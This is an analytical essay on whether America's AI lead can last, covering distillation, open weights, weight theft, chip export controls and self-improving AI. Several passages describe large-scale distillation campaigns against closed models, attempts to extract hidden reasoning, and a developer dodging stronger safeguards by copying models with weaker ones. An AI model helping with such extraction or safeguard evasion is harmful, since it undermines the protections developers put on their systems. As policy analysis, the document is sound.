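Google could study ChatGPT from the day it came out, and Chinese developers can study American models too. The most direct way to learn from a finished model is distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). American companies say that Chinese developers have distilled their models on an enormous scale. If copying explains most of China's progress, China might struggle to overtake a leader that slowed down or stopped sharing.

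### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A network that recognizes objects in photos gives every possible answer a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. Each answer's probability is proportional to e^(score/T), where T, called the temperature, is normally 1. Here is an invented example for one photo:

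| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6 | 88.1% | 57.4% |
| Wolf | 4 | 11.9% | 34.8% |
| Car | −2 | 0.03% | 7.8% |

A person labeling a photo of a dog would just write "dog". The teacher model's probabilities also show that the photo looks much more like a wolf than a car, and a higher temperature makes such differences easier to learn from. The student model trains to reproduce the whole set of probabilities.

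Hinton, Vinyals and Dean tested this on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, once they corrected its tendency to underestimate how common 3s were. It could only have learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits, such as an 8 that looked a bit like a 3.

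A chatbot also works with probabilities. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a list of perhaps 100,000. But companies that sell access to closed models usually show only the chosen text, so outsiders need a different method:

1. They send the teacher a large number of questions and tasks.
2. They save its written answers.
3. They throw out the bad ones, such as mathematical solutions with the wrong result.
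4. They train the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, just as it learned from ordinary text.

A written answer contains less information than a full set of probabilities, because it shows only one choice at each step. But if the teacher writes out its reasoning, the student can learn the method as well as the answer. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the grades for reinforcement learning.

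Distillation does not give the follower the teacher's weights, its training data or the expertise to build the teacher's successor. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, says that the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the follower can get and how much compute it has for training.

### From copying style to copying reasoning

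Early experiments suggested that training a model on another model's written answers led to mostly superficial improvements. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the trained models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

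On a set of factual questions, though, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 percent after it trained on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent. Training on 6,000 questions and answers similar to the test raised the model's score to 27 percent. It could therefore learn a narrow skill fairly well, but the general conversations had mostly taught it to sound like ChatGPT.

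That result is now mainly of historical interest, because models that write out long chains of reasoning make much better teachers. In January 2025, the paper on DeepSeek-R1 described a direct comparison. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples that it had produced mostly with R1. It also gave the same small model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without R1's examples:

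| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Small model, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1 itself | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Distilling R1 into a small model worked much better than having the small model learn by trial and error, although the distilled model still scored below R1 on all three tests. The comparison leaves out the cost of creating R1, which distillation required. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was cheap and effective, but that going beyond the existing frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

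A student model may need very few examples if it already has the relevant knowledge. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by a Google model. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50 percent. That is only seven more correct answers out of 30, so the size of the gain is uncertain. 1,000 examples can't teach much mathematics, so they probably taught the model to work for longer and check its steps.

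Copying can take even less computing when the student has access to the teacher's probabilities. In its technical report on Qwen3 (2025), Alibaba describes having an 8-billion-parameter student write its own solutions while a larger Qwen model supplied probabilities at each token. The student's AIME 2024 score rose from 55.0 to 74.4 percent, using 1,800 hours of chip time. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point took 17,920 hours and raised the score to only 67.6 percent. Alibaba had the probabilities because it owned the teacher. Other developers can get them from an open-weight model, but not from a closed model that shows only text.

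The most recent experiments come mostly from the companies trying to prevent copying. In November 2026, OpenAI described its defenses in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security work, and that those given a teacher's exact reasoning did better than those given only summaries. The difference remained after a little reinforcement learning.

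Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says distillation produced large gains in programming, reasoning and the use of software tools in the company's own experiments. Distillation could also help a student model acquire dangerous biological or cyber skills, even when the copied exchanges had little to do with those subjects. That would be a big change from 2023, when broad imitation made a model worse at answering factual questions. But Anthropic describes these gains only in general terms, and it has an interest in persuading governments that copying is a serious problem.

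### What American companies disclosed in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI sent American lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its models and those of other companies, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each made up of a request and the model's response. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

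The numbers in Anthropic's September report were far higher:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

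The number of exchanges DeepSeek was collecting each day in July was several times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of the growth may come from better detection.

The number of exchanges differs from the number of training examples. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of them for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

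Some developers also used Claude as a research assistant. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used it to help build training tasks and study new model designs, while Zhipu had it write tasks and filter training data. This way, a follower can benefit from a better model without training on the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* followed on September 30. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in early July and stopped the campaign on July 28, by which time about 15,000 users were involved. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this.

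On September 8, the National Security Agency and other US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the allegations were groundless, though it defended distillation more than it denied it. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

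The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment on an earlier accusation in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). DeepSeek answered an older charge when the journal *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, saying that it had not trained R1 by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model probably included some text generated by other companies' AI.

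It seems very likely that large-scale distillation happened. Several companies and government agencies report it, and Anthropic cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that called it a "back door" that Chinese laboratories depend on. The exact counts, and who was behind each account, are much harder for outsiders to check.

### How much of the catch-up does it explain?

Anthropic says the rapid advances of the laboratories it accused depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. Both could be true, because "significant part" could mean a fifth or four fifths.

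Nobody has published a good estimate of how much foreign AI releases depend on the public capabilities of American models. *America First*, a 2026 newsletter essay, proposes measuring this for each release and describes its own argument as speculation until someone does. The question became urgent after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. American officials accused Moonshot of copying, but researchers complained about the lack of evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*).

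Most of the campaign that OpenAI detected came too late to explain Kimi K3, because Brockman was already discussing the model on July 22, a few days before the activity peaked. Earlier copying could still have helped.

Weak evidence suggests that copying is not the main reason some Chinese developers have better models than others. Alibaba collected more than six times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot did, but Moonshot had the better model on Epoch's index. The evidence is weak because Anthropic can count only the exchanges it detects, and a few well-chosen exchanges may improve a model more than millions of ordinary ones.

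DeepSeek has also shown that it can produce reasoning ability without a teacher model. It trained R1-Zero from an ordinary language model using only reinforcement learning, with automatic checks of the final answers. The model's score on AIME 2024, a math competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

Chinese models are closest to American ones in programming and everyday agent tasks, which are among the skills Anthropic says the campaigns targeted. They are further behind in research-level mathematics and long cyberattacks. We would expect this pattern if copying helped a lot, but also if Chinese companies concentrated on what customers pay for.

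Even 151 million exchanges contain little text compared with everything a model trains on. If the average exchange contained 5,000 tokens, a figure assumed here for illustration, Alibaba would have collected about 755 billion tokens. It trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, almost 50 times as many. Copied answers therefore can't have supplied most of the training data for Chinese models. But the R1 experiment shows that a relatively small amount of good reasoning, added near the end of training, can greatly improve a model.

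The evidence suggests that distillation has saved Chinese developers time and money, probably most of all in the last stages of training. It neither supports nor rules out the 80 percent share that Gan's model needs for diffusion, since diffusion also includes every other way of learning from the leader.

### Open weights and published methods

Publishing a model's weights shares more than selling access does, and the developer can't withdraw them later. Anyone with enough chips can train the model further or use its full output probabilities to teach another model. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China.

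A newcomer that builds on open weights skips the first and most expensive stage of training. It starts at the level of the best open model, which trails the best closed ones by some months. However, it doesn't get the training data or the experience of building the model.

Since the best open-weight models are now Chinese, open models help small companies and other countries more than they help China catch up with the United States. Chan reports that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Qwen. If China took the lead, open models could also help American developers, but only if Chinese companies kept publishing their best ones. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that these companies seemed to be moving away from doing so.

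Published methods spread in both directions between American and Chinese laboratories. The transformer came from Google, and every important Chinese laboratory used it. Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. DeepSeek later published a version of it that needs less computation, and Z.ai adopted that version, as Chan notes. *America First* points out that American laboratories have also adopted Chinese techniques.

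A method is most useful to a follower with enough compute and skill to apply it. A small university group could read the R1 paper the day it came out and repeat parts of the work with small models, but it could not train R1 itself.

### Staff, theft and knowing that something works

Employees who change companies take with them much of the knowledge that papers leave out. California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor, so an engineer at one San Francisco laboratory can start at another within weeks. This helps explain why the lead changes hands so often among American companies.

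Fewer researchers move between the United States and China, but some do. In 2025, the Chinese company Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and made him its chief AI scientist. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions six years later. But China doesn't depend on returning experts. Zegart and Johnston (2025) found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never studied or worked abroad.

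Unlike distillation and open weights, theft could give a follower a model that the leader has never released. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) judged that companies could not yet protect their weights from the most capable state hackers.

A small mistake can be enough for a model to spread beyond its intended users. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online about a week later.

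A thief could use a stolen model to help with research and to train other models through distillation. The developer couldn't cut off access by closing an account, and the thief would have full access to the model's output probabilities. This would speed up the thief's own research, which it would still need to keep up with newer models.

A follower can also gain just from learning that something is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1 and showed that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to reason. OpenAI kept the details of the method secret and showed users only summaries of the reasoning. Yet Google released a reasoning model within about three months, and on January 20, 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot both published methods for building one.

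Nobody knows how far each of these labs had got before September. But research on reasoning had many possible directions, and everyone learned from OpenAI's announcement which one was worth using their chips on. Secrecy can't prevent this unless the leader also hides what its models can do, which a company that wants customers is unlikely to do.

### Can a copier take the lead?

CNAS (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes distillation as helping China "remain an even faster follower." On this view, copying can bring a follower close to the leader but never past it. There is good reason to believe this, since a follower can't copy a model before getting access to it, and in most experiments the student model performs somewhat worse than its teacher.

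The first reason is stronger than it may appear, because even a quick copier needs time. While MiniMax was collecting exchanges, Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. But MiniMax still had to collect enough answers, train its own model and test it, and by then the leader may have a better model.

The second reason is weaker, since no mathematical law prevents a student model from outperforming its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, the student performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, far above its teacher. It already had knowledge from earlier training, and the weak teacher's answers were enough to bring much of it out.

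A student can also learn from several teachers. Suppose one American model scores 90 in mathematics and 70 in programming, and another scores 70 and 90. A student that reached 86 in both by copying the better teacher in each subject would average 86, compared with 80 for each teacher, so it would lead on a general index without leading in either subject. Real frontier models differ much less than this, so the advantage would be small.

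The most realistic way to pass the leader is to copy first and then improve independently. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by learning to predict the moves of strong human players. It then played against versions of itself, and the improved network won more than 80 percent of its games against the network that had only imitated humans. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go has a clear winner, so the program could keep improving without a better teacher. A computer can also check many of the answers in mathematics and programming, but it is harder to check whether a business plan is good.

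Copying alone is unlikely to put a country in the lead, but it can bring the country close enough that it could take the lead through its own research.

### When leaders share less

*America First* uses the same facts to argue that the United States could slow AI progress without a treaty. If Chinese laboratories depend on American models, slower American releases would slow Chinese progress too. This is right, but the effect would not be immediate. As in Gan's model, followers could still learn from the leader's existing discoveries and from their own research.

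Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI capabilities spread too fast for any country to keep a lasting lead. He cites a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two percent in 13 months. Those percentages, like the later figure of 2.7 percent, are based on Arena ratings, which have an arbitrary zero point. The measured lags better support his broader claim that AI leads last months instead of years. But all of those lags come from a period when American companies sold access to most of their best models, and the companies could share less in several ways.

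**Publishing less.** When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, design or training data. Chinese developers took 14 months to surpass GPT-4. Their later lags were much shorter, even though American companies remained secretive. Secrecy may slow followers, but it has not kept them 14 months behind.

**Hiding the reasoning.** According to O'Shei, OpenAI reports that attempts to extract protected reasoning in its internal tests succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. However, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defenses that seem effective right after distillation fail once the student model is also trained with reinforcement learning. O'Shei objects that hiding the reasoning also hurts honest customers,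 who need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong.

**Restricting access.** Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but it still counted about 190 million exchanges in the campaigns it described in September. Stricter safeguards can protect a particular skill. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's cyber abilities after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Stricter safeguards therefore work much better if all the leading companies adopt them.

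**Keeping models internal** is the only one of these measures that completely stops distillation of the newest model, as long as nobody steals it. Suppose a follower matches each of the leader's models five months after gaining access to it. If the leader uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it, the lag could grow to 11 months. It would grow less if the follower found the same improvements independently or learned enough from the leader's older models.

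A company that withholds its best model loses the income from it, which it may need for its next data center. If a competitor then releases a model that is almost as good, the company has lost the customers, and followers can distill the competitor's model instead. A national policy of keeping models internal would avoid that problem, but American businesses would also have to do without the best models.

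Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which depends on both stopping distillation and closing the loopholes in chip controls, but it doesn't say how much each would contribute. Stopping distillation would most affect a follower with little compute, which doesn't have enough to rediscover everything on its own.

China could restrict access too if it took the lead. But Chinese companies want foreign customers, and serving them would let Americans test the models and learn what is possible. If China did cut off access, American developers would have to rely mainly on their own research, and they have far more chips for that than Chinese developers have today.

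## Computing power, efficiency and chip export controls

Followers can copy a model's answers or read a paper about a new method, but every chip they use has to be manufactured, so compute might be the part of a lead that doesn't spread. Parrack argues that the real American advantage over China in AI is a lead of several years in compute rather than a few months in research, and that the United States therefore has room to slow down.

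### The size of the American lead in compute

Parrack's ratio of nine to one is at the high end of recent estimates. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put the American and Chinese shares of AI chips in 2024 at 75 and 15 percent, or five to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave 77 and 12 percent, or about 6.4 to one. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang put the ratio at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

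The estimates cover different years and may count different chips. Chinese companies can rent American chips in other countries, so they can use more compute than there is in China.

Even the lower ratios amount to a long lead. If China had one ninth of American compute and doubled it every year, it would take a little over three years to reach today's American level. If it doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for both countries, it would take 19 months. The United States would keep building in the meantime, so the ratio might not shrink.

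### What the extra chips are good for

More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so Parrack expects a laboratory with 3.5 times the compute to do research only about 1.9 times as fast. A formula in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a similar answer. It treats progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With equal labor, 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.8 times as fast, and nine times the compute makes it 2.7 times as fast.

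A leader can divert much of its compute from research before it loses this advantage. If an American laboratory had 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one and their models were equally good, it could match the Chinese laboratory's research speed with 29 percent of its own compute. With 57 percent, it would still do research about 1.4 times as fast, and it could use the rest for safety, security or serving customers.

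With equally good models, the United States could also run nine times as many AI workers as China. Parrack calls this a rough minimum and gives a higher figure of 17. That figure assumes that China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and that each spends half a unit on research. China then has half a unit left for running models and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much. If three American companies each spent half a unit on research, the ratio would be 15.

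Running more copies of a model can't always make up for lower quality, though. If a model can't find a way into a well-defended network, nine copies of it may not find one either. The deployment advantage therefore matters most when the two countries' models are about equally good, and less if China's are clearly better.

Parrack also doubts that going as fast as possible would gain the United States much time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A spy who stole an American model could wipe out much of the research lead overnight, so a slowdown that gave companies time to improve their security might protect it.

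### How the compute argument could fail

Parrack considers three objections: that China might pool its compute when American companies couldn't, that export controls might fail while the United States was going slowly, and that the United States might lose its lead by accident.

Pooling China's compute in one laboratory is a serious possibility, because the gap in compute is much smaller between the two laboratories than between the two countries. The American laboratory has 3.5 times as much compute as the leading Chinese one, so if the Chinese laboratory has less than 29 percent of China's compute, pooling all of it would give China more than the American laboratory has. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that what matters is whether China can give one laboratory enough chips, not how many each country has in total. It judged that China had access to enough chips to match the leading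 American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000. But if the trend in chips per training run continued, training one frontier model in 2030 would take millions.

Pooling would also require Chinese companies to take chips away from paying customers and hand them to a competitor. The United States could respond by pooling its own chips, and China would then face the full ratio of American to Chinese computing power.

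If export controls failed, the American advantage would shrink but not disappear. In the most lenient case in *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis of American technology policy, America's advantage over China in computing power falls to three to one by 2030. By Tadepalli's formula, American research would then be 1.6 times as fast as Chinese research, instead of 2.7 times.

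An accidental loss of the lead bears most directly on whether a loss would be permanent. Suppose China gets six months ahead and both countries then go at full speed. Even without learning anything from Chinese models, an American laboratory that does research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one would make up 0.9 months of Chinese progress every month and draw level in under seven months. At 2.7 times as fast, it would take about three and a half months.

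But these speeds assume that both sides have equally good AI to help with the research, and a China six months ahead would have better AI. If that AI made its research more than 1.9 times as fast as it would otherwise be, the American laboratory would fall further behind despite having more chips. Regaining the lead also depends on someone noticing that it had been lost, which would be easy if Chinese companies kept releasing their best models and much harder if they stopped.

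### How efficiency erodes a lead in compute

A lead in compute keeps rivals from matching a particular result only for a while, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models from different years on a single capability scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Their estimate was higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

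At that rate, a result that takes one unit of compute today takes 1/6^t units after t years. A follower with one ninth of the leader's training compute can match the result when 6^t = 9, which gives t = ln 9 / ln 6 = 1.23 years, or about 15 months. The answer changes with both numbers:

| Leader's advantage in training compute | Efficiency improves 3x a year | 6x a year | 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
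| 3.5 times | 14 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 9 times | 24 months | 15 months | 11 months |
| 17 times | 31 months | 19 months | 15 months |

Chinese models have recently trailed by about four to eight months, well under the calculated 15. One reason could be that the compute ratio between laboratories is a better guide than the ratio between countries. At a ratio of 3.5, efficiency gains alone would close the gap in about eight months. The calculation also assumes that the follower's compute stays constant. If that compute doubled every year, the 15 months would fall to about 11.

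Those reasons don't explain why the smaller Chinese companies are so close behind. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Efficiency gains alone would take more than 15 months to make up for a tenfold difference. Yet the US government's testers found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was about as capable as an OpenAI model from six months earlier. Spending on compute covers much more than training, so the difference in training compute for this one model could be far smaller, and distillation probably helped too.

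A follower with less compute would wait longer if it benefited less from the leader's methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If efficiency improved only fourfold a year at the follower's scale, a ninefold disadvantage would take 19 months to overcome. The real effect may be modest, however, because a ninefold difference in scale is small compared with the 100,000-fold difference in Davidson's example.

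Efficiency gains also help the leader. By the time the follower has matched an old result with fewer chips, the leader can apply the same improvements to more chips and get a better result. More efficient methods can therefore keep the follower's lag short without letting it overtake the leader.

### Why training compute and total compute differ

The largest training runs use only a small part of a country's compute. The rest goes to experiments, running models for customers and other work. RAND notes that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A country with much less compute can therefore still train a model of the same size if it leaves less for everything else.

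The training runs are smaller than many people thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes reinforcement learning and worried that training runs this small would undermine agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Another user replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest could have used more.

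Kaplan's statement seems to conflict with Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership*, which calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company can use a great deal of compute to discover a method, even if the final training run then needs little. A follower that learns the method can skip most of the failed experiments that led to it, but still needs the chips to discover something new.

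A lead in compute is therefore more useful for finding the next improvement first than for staying far ahead of an imitator. For the same reason, a former leader with many chips has a better chance of regaining the lead than one with few.

### What the export controls restrict

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it and its allies also restrict the equipment for making them. But the United States licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that Blackwell clusters are only 1.5 times as good for training as clusters of the older chips, so Chinese laboratories with enough older chips could build equally capable supercomputers at 50 percent extra cost.

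Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), then issued a rule to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its three main parts, which took effect on November 19:

- A data center in a third country needs a license to use advanced chips if it provides significant compute to companies with headquarters in China.
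- Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to a qualifying American company.
- Factories that make chips for outside designers have fewer ways to show that a chip isn't a restricted one.

Some gaps remain in the chip export controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company can legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

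### Smuggling

Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Some of their evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. The main reason is that China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records the first country it goes to. A server made in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures, but not as an export to China in Taiwan's.

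That alone doesn't prove smuggling, because the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary ones. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be about 220,000 chips. They would use 0.44 gigawatts at 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, so most of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate must come from earlier years or from the firm's private data.

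Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, rents Nvidia computing to Chinese customers. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) reports that investigators have looked into whether Megaspeed's chips reached China, which the company denies. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in the region on its trade blacklist in November.

If the estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is right, smuggled chips alone are enough to train a frontier model. Assuming 2 kilowatts per chip, as before, there would be 750,000 of them. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, a tenth of them could perform 10^26 operations in about 39 days. The controls have therefore not stopped China from training models as large as most of Anthropic's, though they may well have limited how many experiments Chinese laboratories can run before a training run.

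### China's own chips

China's main chipmaker, SMIC, can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes SMIC as stuck at 7 nanometers, a generation TSMC was already producing in 2018. The article made a generous forecast for Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips:

| Year | Huawei AI chips | Computing power compared with Nvidia's output |
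|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2% |

Huawei's share is forecast to fall even as its output grows fivefold, because Nvidia is expected to sell more chips, and more powerful ones, each year. But the forecast covers only one company, and it could prove as wrong as the CIA's estimates of the first Soviet bomb.

### Do the controls hold China back or help it?

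Chan blames China's compute shortage on limited capital as well as the controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The AI Futures Project estimated that the controls made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. If that were their only effect, removing them would let Chinese companies buy 60 percent more compute with the same money, and a ratio of nine to one would fall only to 5.6 to one. The controls also limit how many chips are for sale at any price, so the real effect could be larger.

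Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others who oppose tighter controls argue that such controls push China to build its own chip industry, and that keeping China dependent on American compute would be better. IFP thinks that selling China more chips would add to its compute and probably do little to slow its efforts to make its own chips. Rhodium Group also expects Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance.

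Rhodium Group's projections allow a rough test of Huang's argument. They give the ratio of American compute to the compute available to Chinese companies:

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls, with Chinese customers renting from American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls on smuggling, rental and H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

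In the worst case for strict controls, Chinese production grows quickly only because of them. Even then, the ratio in 2030 is five to one under either policy, and strict controls have the better result in 2027. If Chinese production would grow at the same speed anyway, strict controls are clearly better for the American lead. The projections stop in 2030, though, and after that American controls would do much less harm to a China with a strong chip industry of its own.

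Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 from six to 12. This implies that about half of the compute Chinese companies would otherwise have that year depends on smuggling, rental and licensed H200s. The American lead therefore depends partly on enforcement, which a future government could relax. Stricter enforcement could lead China to retaliate.

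The value of the controls also depends on when the most important AI progress happens. The AI Futures Project expects it in 2027 and 2028, while SMIC is still catching up. If that's right, a Chinese chip industry that became competitive in the 2030s would be too late to affect the outcome. The case for strict controls is weaker for anyone who expects the competition to last for decades.

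## Whether self-improving AI could make a lead permanent

All the leads described so far arose while people did most of the research. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over that work and each improvement speeds up the next, is the best reason to think AI will break the historical pattern.

A follower that always trails by six months could still fall far behind in capability if progress speeds up. If AI capability doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If the doubling time shortens to one month, the leader is six doublings ahead, or 64 times as capable.

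Faster progress has already widened the capability gap that comes with a given time lag, though on a smaller scale than self-improving AI might. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months at first, but about every three months since 2024. At these rates, a six-month lag used to mean a 1.8-fold difference in task length and now means a fourfold one.

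### The feedback loop

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. Better AI systems do more of the research, which is like hiring more researchers, and this leads to still better AI. If AI could match expert researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 2 million to 200 million of them. Most of the debate is about software because developers can use a better program immediately, while new chips take years.

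The self-improvement loop has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Economists compare the two forces with a number called r. If r is above 1, progress keeps speeding up, and if it is below 1, progress fades. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the uncertainty is large enough that two of the three ranges include values below 1. The estimates may also be too high, because they come from years when computing power was also growing quickly.

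If the estimates are right, each doubling of software efficiency would take 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from 4.5 months for the first doubling, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. The table applies the same formula to two developers with equal compute, one of which retraces the other's path six months later:

| Months since the leader fully automated its research | Leader's software efficiency | Follower's software efficiency | Leader's advantage |
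|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 times |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.6 times |
| 12 | 13 | 2.6 | 5 times |
| 15 | 54 | 5.2 | 10 times |
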